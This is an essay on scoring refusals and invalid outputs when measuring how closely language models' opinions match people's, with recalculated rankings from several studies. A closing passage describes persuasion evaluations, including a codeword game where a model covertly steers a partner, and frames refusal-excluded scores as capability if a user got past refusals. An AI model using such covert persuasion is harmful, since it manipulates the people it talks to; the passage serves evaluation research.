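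Scoring non-answers as neutral hides the difference between a model that chooses the neutral option and one that doesn't answer. Suppose half the public strongly agrees with a statement, the other half strongly disagrees, and the evaluator uses the average as the reference answer. The average is the midpoint, so a model that refuses gets an error of zero and appears perfectly aligned with the public, even though nobody holds the neutral view.

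### Declining to judge and holding a moderate view

An evaluator who gives the same score to "Abortion should be legal up to 12 weeks" and "I don't take positions on abortion" treats a refusal as support for a compromise. Only the first reply takes a position, a moderate one that plenty of people on both sides reject.

A middle answer is hard to interpret even when a person chose it. Research reviewed by Wachter and colleagues shows that people pick the middle option because they hold a middling view, haven't decided, lack information, find the question ambiguous or don't want to reveal what they think. One of the studies they cite found that offering a middle option makes survey answers more valid on topics where many people are neutral, and less valid on polarising ones. Models often refuse polarising questions, so scoring refusals as the midpoint adds middle answers the models never gave,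 on topics where a middle option already makes answers less valid.

The case for the midpoint is stronger when the reply is a balanced essay and the evaluator cares how it reads. In a pilot study, Timoneda scored 700 answers about abortion from an older GPT model from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Two language models acting as judges later set aside 555 of them, nearly all as refusals. Timoneda had given 347 of these a 5, 203 a 6 and five a 7. So a reader who has to score a both-sides reply puts it near the middle, although more than a third of these replies seemed to lean slightly towards legality. This evidence comes from one reader scoring one system on one topic, and it can't justify giving a 5 to "I can't answer that", which presents neither side.

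### How refusals made six systems look balanced

Timoneda's main experiment shows how much midpoint scoring can hide. It tested six systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In most of the 7,500 conversations, a scripted user first revealed a political identity over seven messages. The abortion conversations used five identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Each system had 50 conversations with each type of user, and the two judges scored every position the system took on a scale from 0 to 10.

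The main question was whether a system's answers moved towards the user's views. Timoneda measured this as the average change in the score for each step from conservative to liberal, first using only the answers that took a position and then scoring every refusal as 5.

| System | Abortion answers refused | Shift per step, positions only | Shift per step, refusals scored as 5 | Worst-case range |
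|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.32 to 1.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 | −2.04 to 2.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 | −2.17 to 2.57 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 | −2.27 to 2.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.55 to 2.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | No positions | No positions | −3.00 to 3.00 |

GPT-5.5's result hardly changes, because it almost always answered. DeepSeek's measured adaptation to its users falls from the highest of any system to about half of GPT-5.5's. Claude's shift almost disappears.

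This happens because the refusals, all scored as 5, far outnumber the answers that take a position. DeepSeek took a position with strongly conservative users only 16% of the time, and those answers averaged 0.09, which is close to a total ban. With everything else scored as 5, its average for these users is about 4.2, inside the 4 to 6 range that Timoneda had registered in advance as neutral.

Midpoint scoring can also hide a change between versions of the same product. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 five months before running it on Grok 4.3. With refusals scored as 5, the two versions had similar averages, 5.10 and 4.72. But when strongly liberal users pressed a second time, the positions Grok 3 took averaged 9.2, while those Grok 4.3 took averaged 3.9.

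On climate change, midpoint scoring instead exaggerated a difference. Gemma's positions stayed close to the scientific consensus, averaging 9.47 with strong sceptics and 10 with users who strongly accepted the evidence. But it declined to take a position about half the time with sceptics, and rarely with anyone else. Scoring those refusals as 5 treated them as claims that the evidence was evenly balanced, which raised Gemma's shift per step from 0.20 to 0.69. Timoneda's refusal figures already show that Gemma treated sceptics differently, without attributing to it a view it didn't express.

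A system that refuses to answer at the end of a conversation may already have expressed a view earlier. In an exploratory analysis, the judges also scored the replies to the user's earlier statements. DeepSeek had often agreed with the user before it declined to take a position. Its last reply before the question averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones.

### What the missing answers could have been

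Unlike midpoint scoring, the method used for the last column of the table requires no assumption about the refused answers. Timoneda placed each one at whichever end of the scale would make the shift smallest, then at whichever end would make it largest.

With five groups of equal size, the shift per step is:

(−2 × m1 − m2 + m4 + 2 × m5) / 10

Here m1 to m5 are the average scores for each type of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. If a system refuses everything, each average could be anything from 0 to 10. The shift is highest, at 3, when the averages are 0 for conservative users and 10 for liberal users. Swapping them gives −3, so Gemma's range is −3 to 3.

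The range widens with the refusal rate because each refused answer could fall anywhere on the scale. If a system refuses the same share s of every group's questions, each group's average can vary by 10 × s, and the range is 6 × s wide. That width would be about 0.4 at a refusal rate of 7% and 5.5 at 92%. The actual ranges for GPT-5.5 and Claude are 0.76 and 5.14 wide because their refusals were not spread evenly across groups.

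GPT-5.5's range is entirely above zero, so it adapted to its users whatever the missing answers might have been. Claude's range allows for strong adaptation, strong opposition or neither. Its measured shift of 0.30 comes from only 65 answers, and we can't tell from the data what it would have said in the other cases. Scoring the missing answers at the midpoint gives a shift of 0.02, which hides this uncertainty.

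Timoneda narrows the ranges with a method by the economist David Lee, applied only to strongly liberal and strongly conservative users. The method assumes that switching a user's identity from liberal to conservative can add answers but never remove them. Claude took a position about seven times as often with the conservative group, so the method discards the highest 86% of that group's answers in one calculation and the lowest 86% in another, which gives the smallest and largest possible differences between the groups.

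For DeepSeek, the difference between the two groups is then 7.8 to 8.4 points on the 11-point scale. It is also clearly above zero for GPT-5.5, Grok and Mistral. Claude's range runs from −0.4 to 4.6, so even with the extra assumption, the difference could still be zero. These narrower ranges cover only conversations in which the system would answer either type of user, and exclude those in which it would refuse both.

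### Placing refusals off the scale

Another option is to treat refusals as a separate category, outside the order of the other answers. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 20 topics and asked each question five times. On topics with two opposing sides, they coded the answers from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, with neutral at 0. They wanted to measure how much a model's answers varied between attempts, and thought they would miss some of this variation if they excluded refusals or counted them as neutral.

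Their solution is to code a refusal as 0.5i, where i is the square root of −1. If ordinary answers lie along a horizontal line with neutral at 0, a refusal sits half a unit above neutral. By Pythagoras's theorem, its distance from an answer x is √(x² + 0.5²).

| Answer compared with a refusal | Distance | Same distance in scale steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Agree or disagree | 0.71 | 1.41 |
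| Strongly agree or strongly disagree | 1.12 | 2.24 |

The two ends of the scale are 2 units, or four steps, apart. A refusal is therefore equally far from both sides of an argument and closest to neutral, but never the same as neutral.

Suppose a model agrees with a statement three times and refuses twice. Kour and colleagues' reliability score is 1 minus half the average distance between pairs of answers. Six of the ten pairs contain an agreement and a refusal, which are 0.71 apart, so the score is 0.79. Counting the refusals as neutral would raise it to 0.85, and excluding them would raise it to a perfect 1, even though the model refused twice.

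Kour and colleagues compare a model only with itself, but an evaluator could use the same distances to compare it with people. If reference answers were spread evenly over the five options, a refusal would have an average error of 1.66 steps, almost the same as the 1.6 steps for a random guess. Its error would also never exceed that of the worst valid answer to the same question, whereas under the maximum-error rule it often does. A model would still score slightly better by answering C than by refusing, so some incentive to disguise refusals would remain.

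The choice of 0.5 is the method's weak point. A refusal would be equally far from both sides at any height above the line, so symmetry can't determine the right height. At a height of zero, the method becomes midpoint scoring. Raising the height increases the penalty for every refusal, so an evaluator who uses the method is still choosing a refusal penalty, though less obviously.

The same paper scores refusals differently in its Non-Neutrality Index, which measures how strongly a model takes sides. The index counts a refusal as 0, the same as a neutral answer, and excludes invalid outputs. Treating refusals as neutral suits the index's purpose, since a business that wants its chatbot to stay out of controversies may be equally happy with a refusal or a neutral answer. But it also makes changes in the index harder to interpret. When the prompt told GPT-4o to reason before answering, its score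 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 and its refusal rate fell substantially. Some of the increase may come from the model answering more often rather than taking stronger positions.

Kour and colleagues' results on abortion show how much this choice can change a model's score. GPT-4 Turbo averaged −1.00, the most pro-choice score possible, but only 9% of its responses counted towards that average. It had no invalid outputs, so the other 91% must have been refusals. If they count as neutral, its average becomes −0.09, and it goes from the furthest from neutral of the ten models to the closest. Neither average alone shows that the model nearly always refuses and is firmly pro-choice when it answers.

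### Modelling refusal and opinion in two stages

Wachter and colleagues keep refusals off the opinion scale by splitting the analysis into two stages. The first estimates whether a model will respond to a statement, and the second estimates the model's position when it does. Both use item response theory, the method behind PISA's scores.

Six models responded freely to 105 statements about US politics, 105 times each. Another language model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". Two of the six were the standard GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.2-1B. The other four were copies that the researchers had trained to sound liberal or conservative, for comparison.

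In the first stage, the chance that a model declines a statement is:

chance of declining = L(a × (θ − b))

L is again the logistic function. θ is the model's general tendency to avoid such statements, and b is the level of that tendency at which a model would decline this statement half the time. The parameter a measures how sharply the statement separates models that avoid politics from those that don't.

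The second stage leaves out the refusals and gives each model a separate left-right score. For each pair of neighbouring options, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", it estimates how far along the left-right scale a model has to be before the second option becomes more likely than the first. The steps between options can therefore differ in size, whereas a mean absolute error treats them as equal.

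The standard GPT-3.5 declined to answer 92.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for its liberal copy and 1.7% for its conservative one. Llama declined 55.0% of the time, and its copies 3.5% and 12.6%. On the statements they did answer, the standard models fell between their liberal and conservative copies. Scoring refusals at the midpoint would have made GPT-3.5 look consistently centrist, even though it mostly declined to answer.

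Wachter and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that standard models are much less biased than earlier studies suggested. The second stage uses only the answers a model gave, about 7% of replies for GPT-3.5, so it has the same weakness as exclusion. A high refusal rate shows that a model avoids politics, but not which way it would lean if it answered. Estimating refusals and opinions together, as in the exam models that Rose and colleagues studied, might help, but it would depend on assumptions about how they are related.

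### Reporting a refusal rate beside the distance score

A simpler way to separate refusals from differences in opinion is to report both how often the model refused and how far its other answers were from people's. Santurkar and colleagues do this with OpinionQA, their set of 1,498 US survey questions. They read the probability that a model gives to each option's letter. The refusal rate is the probability of "Refused" divided by the total for all the options. They then remove "Refused", rescale the other probabilities to add to 1, and compare the result with the public's answers.

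Suppose one model gives "Refused" a probability of 60% and each of four other options 10%. Another gives the four options 25% each and never refuses. After the rescaling, both have the same distribution of opinions and so the same alignment score. The difference between them appears only in their refusal rates, which are 60% and 0%.

When the last option is a hedge, such as "About the same", Santurkar and colleagues give it the average of the other options' codes. If "better" is 1 and "worse" is 2, "about the same" becomes 1.5. That seems right, because someone who says things are about the same has answered the question.

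A refusal rate depends heavily on how the evaluator collects the answers. Santurkar and colleagues found rates as low as 1% to 2% for models trained with human feedback, even though developers encourage such models not to take sides on contentious issues. They looked only at the option letters, not at anything else the model might have written. Wachter and colleagues let GPT-3.5 reply in its own words, and it declined more than 90% of the time. The models and questions also differed, but a model has far less opportunity to decline when it can only choose a letter.

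*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses GlobalOpinionQA, a similar dataset with 2,556 questions from international surveys. The paper compares the probability a model gives each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. Its measure of the difference between the two distributions is based on the Jensen-Shannon distance and ignores the order of the options. Some of the paper's example questions include "Don't know" or "DK/Refused" as an option, and the formula covers all of a question's options.

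Taken as written, this treats declining as an answer like any other. If everyone in a country chooses "agree", a model gets the same minimum score for "strongly agree", "strongly disagree" and "don't know". A refusal is penalized no more than any other wrong answer, and a model gets credit for saying "don't know" as often as people do. However, the measure no longer distinguishes between a slightly wrong answer and one at the opposite end of the scale.

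Durmus and colleagues also give an example that neither approach handles well. When they asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it chose "Depends on the situation", then added that "as an AI system, I do not actually make moral judgments". The researchers describe this as declining to judge, but a refusal rate based on option letters would miss it because the model chose a valid option.

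AI companies have also begun to publish political evaluations. Timoneda describes two from late 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants and graded the answers for bias. Anthropic asked its own and competitors' models to argue for opposing positions in paired prompts, and published their even-handedness scores alongside their refusal rates. Both evaluations vary the slant of the prompt but not the user's identity, and each conversation is a single exchange.

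That design could miss unequal treatment like Claude's on abortion, which is visible only when evaluators break refusal rates down by group, as Kashif and colleagues recommend. Refusal rates can vary as much by language. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

### Comparing models' refusals with people's

People refuse survey questions too, so an evaluator can check whether a model refuses the same ones. Santurkar and colleagues compare refusal rates for models and people, and the comparison is most useful when made for each question separately. Suppose people skip each of 100 questions 5% of the time, while a model always refuses five questions about abortion and answers everything else. Both have an overall refusal rate of 5%, but their rates differ by 95 percentage points on each abortion question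 and by 5 points on each of the others, for an average gap of 9.5 points.

How much this gap matters depends on what the model is for. If researchers want to use it in place of survey respondents, it should decline about as often as people do, and on the same topics. There's less reason to hold an assistant to that standard. A person may refuse to answer for privacy or because they have never thought about the issue, while a company may not want its product to take sides. Comparing an assistant's refusal rate with people's therefore shows how unusual its behaviour is, but not how often it should refuse.

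### Whether two numbers can rank models

One objection to separate reporting is that it doesn't identify the best model. Model P from the earlier examples answers 90% of the questions with an average error of 0.6, while Model Q answers all of them with an average error of 0.8. P's answers are closer to people's, but Q answers more often.

If one model refuses less and its answers are also closer to people's, it is ahead under any reasonable penalty for refusals. When each model is ahead on one measure, the reader can calculate the penalty at which they tie. For P and Q, this is 2.6 steps, since 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.8. Anyone who thinks a refusal is less harmful than a 2.6-step error should prefer P. An evaluator who reports only a combined score chooses the penalty for the reader, who can't undo that choice without the refusal rate.

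Santurkar and colleagues give a more basic reply, that opinion scores shouldn't be used to rank models. They call OpinionQA a probe and not a benchmark, because a closer match to public opinion isn't always better, for instance when a model reproduces people's prejudices. Timoneda goes further and proposes reporting four results for each topic: how many users got an answer, whether getting one depended on their politics, whether the content of the answers did, and what a refusal conveyed. These results would suit a developer's published documentation but would be harder to fit on a leaderboard.

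Many readers will sort a table by its distance column and ignore the refusal rates, which amounts to excluding non-answers. Evaluators can make the refusal rates harder to ignore by printing them with the distances. Kour and colleagues do this in their chart of results by topic, where GPT-4 Turbo's −1.00 on abortion has "(9%)" directly beneath it. Evaluators can also rank only models that answer nearly everything, as Bavaresco and colleagues did with their 98% threshold. If a single ranking must include models with very different refusal rates, the evaluator has to choose a penalty for refusals and should state it next to the scores.

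## How the choice changes reported alignment

A penalty for refusals can decide which model ranks first even when refusals are very rare. ADA-Met is a good test case because Galarnyk and colleagues published both their scores and the number of rules each model refused. They scored every refusal as an error of four steps and reported no alternative, but subtracting four steps for each refusal removes them from the scores. The scores without refusals are therefore new calculations from published results for models from 2023 and 2024.

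### Seven refusals and first place

The 11 models gave 13,200 responses (400 rules with three prompts each) and refused 65 times, or 0.5%. Llama 3.1-8B refused 39 times and Llama 3.1-405B 24 times. Arctic and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused once each, and the other seven models never did.

With the table prompt, Arctic and Llama 3.1-405B had the two best scores. Each source supplied 100 rules, so Llama's score of 0.58 on the confessions forum means 58 steps of error. Its four refusals account for 16 of those steps. The 96 rules it answered account for the other 42, an average of 0.44 per rule.

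| Source of the rules | Arctic | Llama, refusals scored as 4 | Llama's refusals | Llama, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit confessions | 0.47 | 0.58 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Reddit disputes | 0.46 | 0.49 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Everyday stories | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| *Dear Abby* | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.63 |
| All 400 rules | 0.51 | 0.55 | 7 | 0.49 |

Under the maximum-error rule, Arctic is closer to people than Llama is, both overall and on three of the four sources. Excluding Llama's seven refusals changes its score to (221 − 28)/393 = 0.49, which makes Llama the closer model overall and on three of the four sources.

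Rounding can't account for this reversal. The published scores have two decimals, so a model's total could be off by half a step for one source and by two steps for all four. If all the rounding had gone in Llama's favour, its true score without refusals would be 195/393, or 0.496, which is still below Arctic's lowest possible score of 202/400, or 0.505.

For treatments between a four-step error and exclusion, the result depends on the error assigned to each refusal. If that error is c steps, Llama and Arctic tie when (193 + 7c)/400 = 204/400, which gives c = 11/7, or about 1.57 steps. Because of rounding, the tie could fall anywhere from 1.0 to 2.1 steps. The table applies the treatments from earlier sections to Llama's seven refusals. Arctic scores 0.51 under every treatment.

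| Treatment | Steps per refusal | Llama's score | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-error rule | 4 | 0.55 | Arctic |
| Item maximum | 2 to 4 | 0.52 to 0.55 | Arctic |
| Average random guess | 1.6 | 0.51 | Tie |
| Midpoint scoring | 0 to 2 | 0.48 to 0.52 | Depends on the reference answers |
| Exclusion | None | 0.49 | Llama |

So an evaluator could defend either model as the best aligned, or call it a draw, without changing a single answer.

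Exclusion is also flawed here, because Arctic's score still includes the seven rules that Llama refused. On the 393 rules that both models answered, Arctic would keep its lead if its errors on the other seven totaled more than 11 steps, an average of more than 1.57 per rule. This figure is the same as before because comparing only the shared rules ranks the models in the same order as giving Llama Arctic's error on each rule Llama refused. An average of 1.57 would be about three times Arctic's usual error, and most of its answers were at most one step off. But the refused rules were sensitive, and Arctic may have been unusually bad at them.

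The two irrelevant answers add another small uncertainty, since Galarnyk and colleagues don't attribute them to any model. If Arctic gave both with the table prompt, and the refusal counts don't already include them, its score without them would be 196/398, or 0.492. Llama's score is 0.491, so the reversal would shrink to a tie.

In the study by Zahraei and colleagues, withheld answers were off by the equivalent of about 1.1 steps on average. If Llama's seven withheld answers had been that close, it would have scored 0.50 on all 400 rules, just ahead of Arctic. Withheld answers in the study were also closer to human data than freely given ones on three measures of distance between whole distributions. The study used other models and questions, so its results make Llama's lead only a little more plausible.

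Across the three prompts, excluding refusals changes the overall order only for Arctic and Llama 3.1-405B with the table prompt. That change is at the top of the ranking, in the result that Galarnyk and colleagues highlight. It occurs with 0.5% of outputs missing, whereas *GYROval*'s rankings hardly moved with 1.8% missing, so the overall share of non-answers is a poor guide to whether they affect the ranking. In the ADA-Met experiment, one of two closely matched models gave all of the pair's table-prompt refusals.

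### A large gap that disappears

The effect is bigger on the confessions forum with the plain prompt. The maximum-error rule makes Llama 3.1-405B, which scores 0.60, look clearly better at judging what people think than Llama 3.1-8B, which scores 0.77. However, the smaller model refused nine of the 100 rules, and those refusals account for 36 of its 77 steps of error. The larger model refused four, which account for 16 of its 60 steps.

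Without the refusals, the scores are 41/91 = 0.45 for the smaller model and 44/96 = 0.46 for the larger one. This difference is within rounding error, so the two models were about equally close to people on the rules they answered. The gap of 0.17 came almost entirely from the difference in how often they refused.

The larger model still deserves some credit for answering more. The two models tie when the penalty for a refusal is 0.6 steps, and the larger model leads at any higher penalty. At 1.6 steps, the scores are 0.55 and 0.50. Nearly any penalty therefore ranks the models in the same order as the maximum-error rule, but a milder one gives a much smaller gap. On all 400 rules, the larger model also had the lower error without refusals, at 0.55 against 0.62.

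Counting refusals as the maximum error changes a model's score much less when its other answers are already bad. When the prompt described each option, Llama 3.1-8B had an average error of 2.46 steps with its 11 refusals included and 2.42 without them. Its answers were worse on average than random guesses. If each refusal had counted as an error of less than 2.42 steps, the model would have improved its score by refusing more often.

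The prompt also changes which questions a model answers. Llama 3.1-8B refused 20 rules with the plain prompt but only eight with the table, so a comparison limited to answered rules would use a different set of rules for each prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive models acting as judges are to wording, raises this problem for its own results. One judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another declined none of them. Since rewording a prompt can make a judge start or stop answering, the wording being tested partly determines which items are answered.

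### When two models change places

A general condition shows when the maximum-error rule will reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has a refusal share s and an average error e on the questions it answers. Its score on a scale with K options is (1 − s) × e + s × (K−1). Subtracting this from the largest possible error, K−1, gives:

(K−1) − score = (1 − s) × (K−1 − e)

The right-hand side is the model's coverage multiplied by the distance between its average error and the worst possible error. A higher product means a better score. If Model P has the smaller error on answered questions but also the lower coverage, it falls behind Model Q when:

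(1 − s_P) × (K−1 − e_P) < (1 − s_Q) × (K−1 − e_Q)

Llama 3.1-405B with the table prompt answered 98.25% of the rules, so its product is 0.9825 × 3.51 = 3.45. Arctic answered all of them, so its product is 1 × 3.49 = 3.49, and Llama falls behind. Three refusals in 400 would have been enough to put Llama behind, given the same average error on the rules it answered.

The same approach gives the refusal cost at which any two models tie. If P refuses more often than Q, that cost is:

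c* = [(1 − s_Q) × e_Q − (1 − s_P) × e_P] / (s_P − s_Q)

P ranks ahead when the error assigned to a refusal or irrelevant answer is below c*, and behind when it is above c*. If P has the smaller error on answered questions and c* is below K−1, excluding refusals and irrelevant answers puts P ahead, while scoring them as the maximum error, K−1, puts it behind.

Each extra percentage point of refusals adds about (K−1 − e)/100 to the score, or 0.035 steps for a model that is half a step off on a five-option scale. The four best models with the table prompt scored 0.51, 0.55, 0.56 and 0.60, so a difference of a point or two in refusals is enough to reorder adjacent models. At much higher refusal rates, the score depends almost entirely on the penalty. A model that refused 92% of questions, as Claude did on abortion in Timoneda's experiment, and was half a step off on the rest would score 3.72,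 of which 3.68 would be penalty.

Each failure counts as a larger error, in scale steps, when the scale is longer. *LLAMADRS* (2025), which tests how well models rate depression from clinical interviews, also uses the maximum-error rule. Items are rated from 0 to 6, and the total can reach 60. Unreadable, missing or out-of-range ratings count as an error of 6 on an item or 60 on the total, so that models gain nothing from invalid outputs or from abstaining selectively. That is a sound reason to penalize failures, but the size of the penalty can greatly change the reported error. If a model's valid totals are off by five points on average and 5% of its outputs fail, its mean absolute error is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 60 = 7.75, and more than a third of that comes from the failures. For a patient whose true total is 20, a failure counts as an error of 60, even though the worst valid rating would be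 only 40 points off.

### The same reversal with newer models

The maximum-error rule would also change the leader in the survey comparison by Wightman and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an alignment score of 0.746 on the 48 questions it answered, ahead of Mistral Large with 0.717 on all 53. Because their score divides the distance by the number of options, an answer at the largest possible distance scores 0.20 on a five-option question and 0.09 on an 11-option one. If Claude received those scores for its five missing questions, and all questions counted equally, its average would fall to between 0.68 and 0.69, behind Mistral.

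Here the maximum-error ranking seems out of line with the other evidence. Claude would keep its lead if its missing answers scored at least 0.44 on average. On a five-option question, that allows an average error of up to 2.8 steps, well above the 1.6 steps expected from random guessing. Claude also led on the 45 questions that every model answered, by 0.745 to 0.708. Mistral Large, which would rank first under the maximum-error rule, tended to choose middle options, a pattern that rule encourages.

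The calculation penalizes Claude only for the 9% of questions it never answered, although 20.8% of its attempts produced no valid answer. Penalizing every failed attempt would widen Mistral's lead.

### The range a score could take

An evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest scores that the missing answers allow, as Timoneda did, instead of assigning refusals a single error value. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to the economist Charles Manski's 1989 work. The approach makes no assumption about why data are missing, so the resulting range is as credible as possible but often imprecise. Assuming that the missing answers resemble the observed ones gives a single figure, but it may be much less credible.

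*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) bounds the average answer on a K-point ordinal scale. Each missing answer could be at either end of the scale, so the width of the bounds is K−1 times the share of missing answers. The bounds for a distance score are usually narrower, because the reference answer limits how far off an answer can be.

At best, each missing answer would have matched the reference answer and added no error. At worst, it would have been at the item maximum. If M is the average item maximum over the missing questions, then:

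lowest score = (1 − s) × e

highest score = (1 − s) × e + s × M

(When the reference answer is a tie such as 1.5, even the best answer is half a step off, so the lowest score is slightly higher.)

The table compares this with the maximum-error rule for Model Z from the first section, which answered two questions with errors of 0 and 1 and refused the third. The reference answer to the refused question varies across the table.

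| Reference answer | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Maximum-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| D | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

The maximum-error score is inside the range only in the first row. Even when many questions are refused, a single one whose reference answer is away from the ends of the scale puts the score outside the range, so it is wrong to call a score under this rule a worst case. The exclusion score, 0.5, is inside the range in all three rows.

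For Llama 3.1-405B with the table prompt, the lowest possible score on all 400 rules is 193/400, or 0.48. The highest is 0.52 if the reference answers to the seven refused rules were all C, and 0.55 if they were all A or E. Arctic's 0.51 is within the range in both cases, so the published results can't show which model was closer to people on the full set.

*JudgeSense* reports worst-case bounds beside the estimate from answered items, and notes that they are wide where refusals are common.

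### When invalid outputs count as failures

Chen and colleagues had four models predict people's answers to US and international surveys and published the results both ways, so their study shows the effect of the choice without any recalculation. One prompt asked for a single answer, and the other asked for a probability for every option, written as JSON. For the second, accuracy was the share of people whose actual answer had the highest predicted probability.

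| Model and survey | Invalid outputs | Accuracy, invalid outputs excluded | Accuracy, invalid outputs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, US | 57% | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, international | 85% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, international | 40% | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, international | 0% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, international | 0% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Counting invalid outputs as failures multiplies accuracy by coverage, so the scores of models that always gave a valid output don't change. Claude Haiku and Llama 3.3-70B score equally well when invalid outputs are excluded, but Haiku scores far lower when they count as failures.

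Most of these replies were probably format failures, since they were concentrated in the prompt that asked for JSON and were worst on long scales. The limit of 100 tokens (word fragments) per reply may have cut some of them short, in which case the evaluators' settings were partly at fault. Chen and colleagues argue that failure is the right label when a simulated respondent must return a usable answer. That's reasonable for someone deciding whether to use the small model with this prompt, but such failures are weak evidence of how well the model can predict people's opinions.

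Only the lower of the two accuracy figures they call bounds is a true bound. If every invalid output were counted as correct, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on the US survey would be 0.79, so the full range is 0.22 to 0.79.

Their distance results show how excluding invalid outputs can make a model look better by removing the harder questions. They measured the earth mover's distance between each predicted distribution and the person's real answer. On the international survey, Haiku had the lowest distance of the four models, at 1.94 steps, compared with 2.22 for Sonnet. But a demographics-only baseline scored 1.67 on the cases Haiku answered and 2.02 on those Sonnet answered. Haiku's cases were easier, probably because its invalid outputs removed many questions with long scales, where errors cover more steps. Relative to the baseline on the same cases, Haiku was 0.27 steps worse and Sonnet 0.20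 steps worse, which puts Sonnet ahead of Haiku.

Evaluators who exclude non-answers can check whether the remaining questions are easier than the full set by comparing how a simple predictor that always answers scores on each, although the model's missing answers remain unknown.

### Refusals that depend on the task

Refusals can affect comparisons between tests as well as between models. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated tests of persuasion on the same 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They scored each refusal as zero, meaning no persuasive effect, then repeated the analysis without refusals.

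Scoring a refusal as zero has different effects on different tests. In one test, a model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, and the score is the change in that person's intentions, from −6 to +6. Zero is the midpoint of that scale, so the rule works like midpoint scoring, and a refusal scores higher than an attempt that backfires. In another test, the score is the share of games a model wins, so a refusal gets the lowest possible score, as it would under the maximum-error rule.

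The eight tests with reliable scores ranked the models quite differently. Their average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, was 0.25 with refusals scored as zero and 0.34 with refusals excluded. More than half of that increase came from Claude Fable 5.1's results on MakeMeSay, a game in which a model tries to make its conversation partner say a codeword without noticing. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game, so scoring refusals as zero makes it appear to have no ability at the game, while excluding them removes it from the ranking.

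Dementaviciute and colleagues explain that scoring refusals as zero measures a model as deployed, while excluding them measures it only when it does the task. The first score is needed to judge what an ordinary user can get the model to do. The second is more relevant to what the model could do if a user got past its refusals, but it is based only on responses that weren't refusals.

Neither figure accounts for indirect refusals. In one test, models were asked to write paragraphs arguing for a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which were scored as ordinary attempts. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63%. The test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38, a much larger change than excluding explicit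 refusals had produced across the tests.
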